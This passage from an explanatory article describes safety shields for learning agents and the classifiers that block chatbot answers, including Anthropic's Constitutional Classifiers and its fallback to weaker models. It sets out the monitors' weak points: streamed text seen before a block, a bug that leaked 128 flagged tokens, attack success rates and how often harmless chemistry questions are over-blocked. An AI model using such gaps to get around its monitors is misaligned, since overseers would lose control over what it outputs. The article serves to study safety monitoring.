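At the start, the right-hand side is 32 + 144.5 = 176.5 metres, so the shield approves. One second later, it is 36 + 180.5 = 216.5 metres and only 168 metres remain, so the shield replaces the acceleration with full braking. At that speed, the train could travel another 23.5 metres before it had to brake, but if it accelerated until the shield's next decision, it would be going too fast to stop in time.

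Full braking is the dummy action here. The train counts as safe if the distance left is at least its stopping distance. Full braking keeps a safe train safe because it reduces both distances by the same amount, and the shield approves acceleration only if the train will still be safe afterwards. A train that starts safe therefore stays safe, and full braking is always an approved action. A train that starts 100 metres from the point at 30 metres per second isn't safe, and no shield can stop it in time, because it overshoots by 12.5 metres even with full braking.

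### Computing a shield from a rule and a model

For the train, a formula separates the safe situations from the rest. Alshiekh and colleagues give a general method for finding them when there are finitely many situations. It treats the problem as a game between the shield, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses among the responses that the model allows:

1. An engineer writes the safety rule as an automaton and supplies a rough model of the environment, also as an automaton.
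2. The software combines the two, so that each state of the game records how far the rule and the environment have progressed. It marks every state that breaks the rule as lost.
3. It also marks a state as lost if the environment could respond in a way that leaves only actions leading to lost states. It repeats this step until it finds no more.
4. In operation, the shield approves an action only if it leads to a state that is not lost.

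Pinisetty and colleagues' monitors for reactive programs use a similar backward search. A shield can allow for the train's momentum because it takes into account the environment's possible responses.

One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, its inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and out at 0 to 1 litre per second at any time. The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and any level above 99 litres is treated as unsafe. The model omits the heater's energy use, which the agent must learn to reduce.

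Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits its model could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did next. An imprecise model therefore leads the shield to block safe actions. If the outflow were always 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

### Correcting an action or offering only safe ones

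A "post-posed" shield is an output-masking filter with a memory: it replaces the agent's chosen action if that action is unsafe. A "preemptive" shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, much as token masking leaves a language model only the permitted tokens. When the train has to brake, a post-posed shield changes "accelerate" to "brake", while a preemptive shield offers only "brake".

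Both kinds of shield enforce the same rule. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. If several safe replacements exist, the agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. It picks an action from outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe.

### Results of the 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without shields in five environments:

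| Environment | Rules | Without a shield | With a shield | Time to build shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Don't hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | Negative rewards during training | No negative rewards, faster learning | 2 s |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent | Negative rewards, never found the best route | No negative rewards, one version found the best route | 0.6 s |
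| Self-driving car | Don't hit walls | Still crashing at the end | No crashes, faster learning | 2 s |
| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | Similar rewards | Similar rewards, no violations | Not given |
| Water tank | Keep the level and valve within limits | Reached the best policy | Reached it much sooner | Under 1 s |

Alshiekh and colleagues plot the rewards as curves and give no totals or counts of violations, so it is hard to say how large the gains were. They conclude that the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones everywhere and usually learned better. The design of the shield also mattered. On the larger grid, the agent that found the best route could rank three actions and was not penalized for corrections. Agents that submitted only one action, or that were penalized, settled on worse routes.

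### How replacement can help an agent learn

Blocking an unsafe action often avoids a large penalty, so almost any safe replacement scores higher. Blocking also lets the attempt continue. In the car experiment, a crash sent the car back to the start, but a shielded car could keep learning from the rest of the route.

An agent can also learn about several actions from one step. Suppose the grid robot ranks north first, then east, then south, and walls block the first two, so the shield moves it south. The robot then updates its estimate for south from the result and can lower its estimates for north and east without hitting either wall. If all three ranked actions are unsafe, it can update four estimates: those three and the one for the action the shield substitutes.

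The trainer has to decide how to score an action that the shield replaced. The trainer can penalize the action, which teaches the agent to avoid it, or give it the reward that the replacement earned, in which case the agent may keep choosing unsafe actions because they appear to work. Even penalties don't guarantee that the agent will stop choosing unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield must stay in place after training under either option.

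A later experiment supports this advice. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors to collect apples and avoid collisions. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
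|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The shielded agents earned more reward during training, but they won fewer games than the unshielded agent after the shield was removed. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agents learned less about the danger from penalties for blocked moves than they would have from real collisions, because a blocked move may come several steps before the collision it could cause.

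### Computing the shield during operation

A shield built in advance has to cover every situation that could arise, and the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield that checked 10 steps ahead in a comparable game and took about six hours to build. Their own shield checks only situations that the agent could soon reach. In their game, the agent controls a snake that can turn only at crossings, so the shield calculates the risks at the next crossing while the snake is still in the corridor.

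For horizons of up to 17 steps, even the slowest of 200 calculations took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The calculation time grows exponentially with the horizon and has no guaranteed upper limit, so the method suits only agents that can wait for an answer, and a train keeps moving towards the point while it waits for its shield.

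The guarantee is also weaker, because this shield estimates the probability of a collision within the horizon and blocks only actions whose risk is too high compared with the safest action. If the safest corridor has a 2% risk and the shield allows up to twice the minimum, it approves corridors with a risk of up to 4%. It never blocks the safest action, so an approved action always exists, but that action may still be dangerous. A short horizon can also miss a danger. The train needs 8.5 seconds to stop from 34 metres per second, so a shield with a five-second horizon could approve an acceleration that made overshooting inevitable.

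In a test with a simpler learning method, an agent that trained and played with a shield won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an unshielded agent. During training, however, one agent scored slightly less with a stricter shield, which blocked every move with more than a 1% risk, than with a shield that set the limit at 50%. The stricter shield kept the agent away from apples that carried even a small risk, which gave its opponent time to win.

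### When the model of the environment is wrong

Suppose wet rails reduce the train's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second each second, but the shield's model still uses 4. The shield approves the first acceleration as before. A second later it applies full braking with 168 metres left, but the train now needs 193 metres to stop and overshoots by 25. The shield approved or chose every action, and the train could have stopped in 150 metres if it had braked from the start.

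The main objection to shielding is that the guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any response outside the model counts as a win for the shield, which then no longer has to enforce the rule. They call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable. Which actions are safe depends on the state of the environment, so without some model nobody could know which ones to block.

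The reply is convincing, since even the test for the train needs a figure for its brakes, but it doesn't specify how accurate the model has to be. A cautious model covers more environments but causes more false rejections. If the shield assumed wet rails all year, it would block the first acceleration on dry rails too, although the train could safely make it.

### Adapting the model from measurements

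Feng and colleagues reduce this drawback with a shield that starts with a cautious model and refines it from measurements. In one of their simulations, the slope of the track is unknown and can add up to 3 m/s² to the train's acceleration. In the worst case, brakes that would slow a train by 4 m/s² on level track slow it by only 1 m/s², and stopping from 30 m/s takes 450 metres instead of 112.5. If measurements show that the slope adds at most 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance falls to about 129 metres.

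The measurements are noisy, so each tighter limit has a small chance of being wrong. The shield deducts that chance from a fixed safety budget and stops refining the limits when the budget runs out. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever breaking the rule is at most the initial budget, provided the environment fits the model's remaining assumptions. One of these limits how quickly the slope can change, so that a measurement also gives information about nearby track. The proof also requires the agent to choose which measurements to combine without knowing their values. Otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones and set too loose a limit.

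They compared agents with no shield, with a fixed shield based on the cautious model and with an adaptive shield. The figures are average rewards after training, over three runs:

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
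| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash in these tests, and the adaptive shield recovered much of the reward that the fixed one lost. The fixed shield made the robot's task impossible because it could never determine where the bridge was, so it never let the robot cross.

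How much a shield protects depends on the size of the budget. The tests with varied tracks allowed a crash probability of 10^−7 per attempt, which adds up to at most 0.1% over 10,000 attempts. When Feng and colleagues raised the budget to 10% per attempt for the train with the noisy sensor, the train crashed 124 times in training, more than with no shield. This is consistent with the proof, because a 10% budget permits hundreds of crashes over the 4,000 or more attempts in training.

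Shielding took 2.5% to 14.3% of training time, or 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step. Refining the limits took most of this time. The remaining work, including checking and replacing actions, took less than a quarter of a millisecond. The larger burden may be on the expert, who has to write the model and prove that it works. Software could prove 27 of the 32 required statements with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

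### Repairing a broken assumption

An adaptive shield of this kind can estimate an unknown number in its model, but an assumption may also fail in a way that changing a number cannot represent. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, either choice breaks a rule, so the shield has no approved action.

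The system checks the assumptions as the agent runs. When one fails, the system pauses the agent, and a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption until it fits what happened. If no controller could then satisfy all the rules, the program weakens the rules as well. The system then builds a new shield, which is much faster in GR(1), a restricted logical language, than for temporal rules in general.

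In the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run at high water only if there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents while the original assumption held and tested them after it failed. Rewards closer to zero are better:

| Method | Kept the rules in training | Kept the rules in the test | Test reward | Actions replaced in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 | n/a |
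| Agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Agent with a repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| Fixed controller using the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 | n/a |

The repairing shield kept the agent within the rules while reducing its reward only slightly, and the agent did much better than the fixed controller. But the 100% refers to the repaired rules, which let the water stay high for as long as methane is present. The masked system complies again partly because the repair loosened the rules. The repaired rules are at least readable, so an engineer can check whether methane should take priority over flooding.

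A second test used a version of Seaquest in which oxygen drained twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. A fixed shield built for the normal rate failed almost every time. The repairing shield always kept the submarine from running out of oxygen by dropping the requirement to reach divers at some depths.

Georgescu and colleagues warn that repairs could become slow when the set of rules is large or failures are frequent. The method also relies on a pause, and it detects a wrong assumption only after the environment has violated it. On wet rails, for example, the first sign of a wrong assumption might be that full braking slows the train too little, and by then a repaired shield could not stop the train in time.

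## Trained classifiers that block a chatbot's answers

No formula separates a school chemistry lesson from instructions for making a chemical weapon, so for standards like this one, companies train the judge on examples. Melo and colleagues' example is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with two judges. The input classifier checks the user's request, and the output classifier checks Claude's answer while Claude is writing it. If either disapproves, the user gets a refusal, which serves as the dummy output.

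### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that name permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of permitting recipes for mustard but forbidding recipes for mustard gas. The developers turn the rules into training data as follows:

1. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests on all the listed topics, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
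2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software makes variants of each example by translating, rewording or restyling it.
4. The developers add ordinary, harmless requests and answers from contractors.
5. They train both classifiers, which start out as copies of a small Claude model, to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

Adding training examples based on the rules about permitted topics improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. Once a classifier has learned to give harmless chemistry a low score, developers can set a stricter threshold without blocking that material.

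*HaloGuard*, a model that Astroware AI has released for anyone to run, extends this approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a constitution with 2,940 subcategories, in which every harmful subcategory is paired with a harmless one that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. On seven public benchmarks, the model's smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. HaloGuard judges only requests, so it is not an output-masking filter.

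### How a score becomes a verdict

The output classifier is a language model with an extra layer that estimates, after each token of the answer, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If this probability rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores after four successive tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.30. The system stops at the third token, although a classifier that checked the text only after the fourth would have approved it. Because a single high score can end an answer, Sharma and colleagues train the classifier on the highest score so far. Training on this maximum alone can be unstable, since it depends on one token per answer, so they start with each token's own score and gradually shift to the maximum.

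Classifiers built to judge unfinished text are also somewhat worse at detecting attacks. In tests, classifiers that completed a written verdict ("The response was ...") detected more attacks than classifiers with the extra layer. Sharma and colleagues use the written verdict for requests but the extra layer for answers, because it is simpler to run while the answer is appearing on the screen.

Before choosing the thresholds, the developers set limits on false rejections. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The developers then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within those limits. So developers partly choose the refusal rate in advance. An earlier prototype, tuned for safety above all, refused about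 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

### What the 2025 version cost

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Using Anthropic's price list, they divided the price of running the classifiers on this text by the price of running Claude on it.

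The input classifier read the 19,323 input tokens and the output classifier read the 607 output tokens. Both were versions of the same small model, so the output classifier accounted for only about 3% of the added compute, or 0.7% of the compute used to run Claude. The rest of the 23.7% went to checking requests. With shorter inputs, the added compute would have been lower and the output classifier's share of it higher.

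On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant. The sample came from all Claude.ai traffic, so some of the 19 extra refusals could have been correct.

The classifiers block questions about chemistry much more often than average. Among 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, an increase nine times as large as on ordinary traffic. They blocked 1.5% of the multiple-choice chemistry questions from a general exam benchmark. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they blocked 26% of the chemistry questions, all of which were harmless.

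If a model got 60% of the GPQA chemistry questions right, and the judge blocked right and wrong answers equally often, the refusals would lower its accuracy by about 16 points. On everyday traffic, the same judge would lower accuracy by at most 0.38 points. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the GPQA questions at the same level of protection, which suggests that the small ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones.

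### Saving computation with a cheap first check

The 2025 output classifier read only the answer, which can look harmless without the question. For example, "Yes, you can take both together" is good or bad advice depending on which two medicines the customer asked about. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The exchange classifier made fewer serious mistakes but needed 50% more computation than the pair, because a larger model had to check the answers.

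The first way they reduce computation is with a cascade, like the model cascades that Kolawole and colleagues studied. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The small one can be overcautious because a false alarm only adds some computation, and the user never notices it.

The small classifier uses about a third as much computation as the larger one and passes on about 10% of exchanges to it, so the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computation needed to run the larger classifier on every exchange. The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but a newer model and better software for the second stage accounted for a factor of 3.

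The first check now made up 77% of the remaining computation (0.33 out of 0.43), so the next reduction had to come from there. When Claude processes a token, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the software normally discards after use. Cunningham and colleagues add a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score harmfulness.

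The probe adds very little computation because it reuses what Claude has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Because the probe's share is so small, the cascade's total computation is roughly that of the second classifier times the share of exchanges that reach it. That share was 5.5%, so the total falls from 0.43 to 0.055, a factor of about 8, which matches the reduction the paper reports.

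Training a probe to score unfinished text requires care because the labels apply to complete exchanges. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that paragraph, since half of the examples that contain it are labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest for harm, so a low score on the shared paragraph adds almost nothing to the training loss. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't cause a whole answer to be classified as harmful.

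When the probe flags an exchange, a second classifier also scores it, and the final score combines the probe's score (55%) with the second classifier's (45%). The combination caught more attacks than either one alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. But the second classifier never runs on exchanges that the probe doesn't flag, so it cannot catch attacks that the probe misses.

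The probe's verdicts also depend on the model's activations. The two-case proof needs fixed verdicts, and a probe gives them as long as the model stays the same, because the same text then produces the same activations. If Anthropic retrains Claude, the same text produces different activations and may get a different verdict. A separate classifier avoids this problem because retraining Claude doesn't change it.

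### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 figures

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the new system adds roughly 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the original. Both figures come from different conditions than the 2025 ones:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Added computation | 23.7% | roughly 1% |
| Model used for that figure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
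| Refusals | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of queries |
| Traffic used for that figure | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
| Forbidden topics | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

Opus 4 is a larger and more expensive model than 3.5 Sonnet, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to its cost. For example, a classifier that costs 1 cent per conversation adds 1% if the model costs a dollar per conversation and 5% if it costs 20 cents.

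The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system records its verdicts on real traffic without acting on them. The rate includes every query that the judge would have refused, probably including some harmful ones, so the share of harmless queries refused may be lower. The judge would have refused fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe passed on to it.

Cunningham and colleagues also give figures for four systems on a more common basis. The first row is their own reconstruction of the 2025 design, with computation set at 100%. A serious failure is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

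| System | Computation | Queries refused | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

By this measure, the old design refused 0.073% of queries, so the refusal rate fell by about a third, much less than 87%. The final system refuses more queries than the two before it. The roughly 29-fold reduction in computation is better supported, although part of it comes from newer models and software.

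The last column is the least certain. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the old design and one in 198,000 on the new one. At the old rate they would have found about four, so the lower number could be luck. The Claude models and some of the questions also changed between rounds.

### Showing text before the verdict

The two-case proof applies if the system holds back each answer until the judge has finished. The refusal needs an exception, like the one for "Ask a pharmacist", because a judge that also reads the request may disapprove of everything that follows a forbidden question, including the refusal.

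Holding back the answer until it is complete makes the user wait. At 50 tokens per second, the average answer in Sharma and colleagues' sample would take 12 seconds to write. The judge is much quicker. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) claim that a chip they have designed but not yet built would return a small safety model's verdict within a millisecond, 38 to 39 times faster than an existing Nvidia chip. That implies the Nvidia chip needs at most about 40 milliseconds.

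Chatbots usually show text as the model writes it, and users like to start reading at once. The system can still check each token before showing it. It then behaves like one of Schneider's truncation automata and guarantees that the text on the screen never scores above the threshold.

This guarantee is weaker than the original, because the user still sees the beginning of an answer that the judge later rejects. Suppose the pharmacy's judge allows "Take four tablets once weekly" for a certain drug but not "Take four tablets once daily". If the words appear one at a time, the judge can reject the answer only at "daily". The customer has already read "Take four tablets once" by the time the refusal appears.

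Sharma and colleagues measured how often an answer is already harmful by the time the classifier blocks it. They took 10,000 answers to attempted attacks, cut each blocked answer at the token where its score crossed the threshold, and had a language model check whether the text before the cut was harmful. The text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The main tests of the 2025 system judged complete answers, so they did not count this kind of failure.

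The guarantee fails altogether if the system displays tokens before the classifier has checked them. If each token appears at once and the verdict arrives 20 tokens later, the user may read up to 20 tokens past the token that triggered the classifier. In a test of the prototype, a software error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One tester appeared to have completely defeated the classifiers until Anthropic traced the result to this error.

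Checking after the whole answer has appeared is even weaker. The service can delete the text or close the account, but the user may have already copied the answer, or a program may have acted on it. An operator can avoid most of this risk by checking the text in small batches and releasing each batch only after it passes. With batches of 25 tokens at 50 tokens per second, the first words would appear about half a second late.

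### Whether the judge matches the written policy

The classifier's decisions depend on how a model interprets the written rules, on a finite set of examples and on the training process. Each of these can introduce errors that the proof doesn't cover, and developers can only estimate those errors by testing.

On 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, the 2025 classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but it is an average over prompts the developers chose. Attackers can choose their own prompts and repeat whatever works. A filter that falsely approves one harmful answer in a thousand on a test may do so every time for someone who has found the right request. The pharmacy has less of this problem because doctors aren't trying to get bad directions past its judge.

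Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data both improved detection, so an operator can reduce false approvals by spending more on either. Some false approvals may be unavoidable, however. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can detect every harmful output when harm is hard to recognise.

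## A weaker model's answer in place of a refusal

If a filter mistakes a harmless chemistry answer for a weapon recipe and replaces it with a refusal, the student who asked gets no help. In June 2026 Anthropic began sending many blocked requests to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them. It had released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has safeguards lifted and is for a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic has published some scores for both, which makes it possible to estimate how much the filter lowers performance.

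### The path of one request

Suppose a toxicologist using the Claude app asks Fable to help redesign a molecule. Classifiers check her request and everything else that Fable reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, this includes the app's memory, search results and files, so text she never typed can trigger a block.

If the classifiers trigger a block, the app reruns the request on a model from Anthropic's Opus series. It shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead, and the user can reword the message.

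The replacement depends on the subject and on the model she started with. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers two later models with similar classifiers:

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with both good and harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
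| Building frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | Unclear | Refusal | Refusal |

The entry is "unclear" because two Anthropic pages conflict. The help page for Fable lists attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the requests that may fall back, but *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for developers, recommends no fallback model for them.

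When a developer's API request to Fable is blocked, the default response is a refusal that names the subject that triggered it. The developer can instead ask Anthropic's servers to retry on a recommended model, or list up to three models to try in order. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* allows two targets for a blocked Fable request, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The servers retry only when a classifier blocks the request. If Fable itself declines to answer, the refusal stands.

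### Blocks before and after the model writes

Some of Fable's blocks happen before the model starts generating, and others interrupt a partly written answer, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Fable. For the early blocks, the system is an input filter, because it releases the other model's answer if the request looks dangerous.

Anthropic's guides describe both kinds of block but give no count of either, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the system masks outputs. Some blocks arrive in the middle of Fable's answer, so the claim in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, that flagged prompts never reached Fable can't be right for every block. The cybersecurity check also begins with a probe on Fable's activations, like the one that Cunningham and colleagues built, and those activations don't exist until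 Fable processes the request.

When Fable is blocked partway through an answer, the API discards the partial text if the program is waiting for the complete answer, and the fallback model, Opus, starts again without seeing it. This behavior is the closest match to the three-line rule. If the program shows text as it arrives, the words already on the screen stay there and Opus continues from them, so the final answer includes the opening that led up to the block.

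Replacement also takes time. When a block comes before any output, the wait for the first word includes the failed attempt. A program that waits for complete answers may be delayed longer. If Fable writes for 8 seconds before the block and Opus then takes 12, the program waits 20 seconds. To avoid repeating the delay at every turn, the API stores which model took over for about an hour and usually sends later requests in that conversation straight to it.

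With that shortcut, the system is no longer transparent. If the toxicologist asks for help with a cover letter after one block, Opus writes it because the conversation has already moved to that model, even though Fable's classifiers would have passed Fable's letter.

### Who judges the second answer

The two-case proof requires the same judge to approve the replacement, but in Anthropic's system the second answer comes from Opus, which has its own classifiers and may also block the request. On the API, a blocked request then goes to the next model on the developer's list, and if all of them decline, the API returns the last refusal. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal.

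So there is a check and a fixed dummy at the end of the chain, but each model has a different judge. Anthropic sets the safeguards for each model according to what that model can do, and its guides describe no step in which Fable's classifiers check an answer from Opus. They would probably reject many such answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 5% of them with Fable and on 57% with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards. (The 5% presumably excludes help from the fallback, since Opus alone completed far more.)

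The proof therefore doesn't show that everything a Fable user receives satisfies Fable's judge. It does hold for a weaker standard, under which an answer passes if the classifiers of the model that wrote it didn't flag it. Every complete answer meets this standard, and so does the final refusal if the standard makes an exception for it. The mixed answers that appear on screen need a further exception, because Fable's classifiers flagged them partway through.

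Whether the weaker standard is good enough depends on how much less Opus can do. Anthropic claims that Fable gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 already did. The gap between the models varies widely by task. Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On reproducing a known weakness from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Falling back to Opus therefore withholds most of Mythos 5's ability on the Firefox task but little of it on the other.

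A block can also come late in a long task. Fable's cybersecurity classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The flag came after 27 turns on average. Opus would then start from whatever the stronger model had found by then, so its score alone may understate what the two models can do together.

### Sessions, tasks and requests

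Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable before release and recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a set of ten benchmarks. The fallback rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

These rates have different denominators, and none of them is the rejection rate r per request. If 20 sessions have ten requests each and the classifiers block only the third request of one session, they block 0.5% of requests but affect 5% of sessions. If that session then stays on Opus, Opus answers eight of the 200 requests, or 4%, which is the figure an operator needs to know how often users get the weaker model.

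The main reason for the higher rates on tests is their subject matter. At launch, Anthropic had set the classifiers to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, which come up more often in difficult exams than in everyday use. Suppose the classifiers block 80% of biology and chemistry questions and nothing else. If these subjects make up 1% of everyday requests and 45% of a science exam, the classifiers would block 0.8% of everyday requests and 36% of the exam. Artificial Analysis found that most of the fallbacks on its index came from scientific questions.

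Longer tasks are more likely to be blocked because each step is another chance for a block. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a block, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of at least one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on coding tasks in a command line, Fable fell back in 20.9% of trials.

### Estimating the loss of accuracy

The change in accuracy is *r* × (*b* − *a*), as before, where *b* is the fallback model's accuracy on the blocked questions and *a* is the accuracy Fable would have had on them. Nobody observes *a* directly, because Fable didn't finish those answers.

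On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Fable with fallback and roughly 46% for Opus 4.8. An estimate needs three assumptions:

- Opus answered every blocked question.
- Opus did as well on the blocked questions as on the whole exam, so b is 46%.
- Fable would have done as well on the blocked questions as on those it answered.

If x is Fable's own accuracy, then 0.91x + 0.09 × 46% = 53%, so x is 53.7%. The filter therefore lowers accuracy by 9% × (53.7 − 46), or about 0.7 percentage points. If it had substituted refusals instead of Opus's answers, the loss would have been 9% × 53.7, or 4.8 points.

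Anthropic's own results suggest a loss of similar size. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on the exam without tools and 64.5% with them. In a later table in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5 scored 57.8% and 63.8%. However, the differences of 1.2 and 0.7 points come from separate runs, and Opus 5 had taken over the biology questions by then.

The system card gives scores for both forms of the model on four other tests:

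| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The filter lowered scores by half a point or less on the first three tests, but by 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench. Opus scores 5.3 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench overall, and 20.9% of trials fell back to Opus, so the simple estimate of the loss is 1.1 points. To lose 3.7 points, the system must have scored about 18 points below Mythos on those trials.

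The blocked tasks may be ones where the stronger model has an unusually large lead, as with the Firefox attacks. Opus may also do worse when it takes over another model's half-finished work. Or part of the gap may be chance, which could easily move the difference by 2 points when each score comes from roughly 445 trials. Even so, the fallback prevented most of the drop in score that refusals would have caused. If Mythos would also have scored 88% on the blocked trials, failing all of them would have lowered the score by about 18 points.

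On some tests the filter replaces all of the model's answers. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, which Fable's classifiers treat as a hacking task. Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench score for Fable. With r at 100%, a Fable user gets roughly Opus 4.8's performance. Opus 4.8 scores 79–88%, depending on the number of attempts, compared with 84–93% for Mythos 5.

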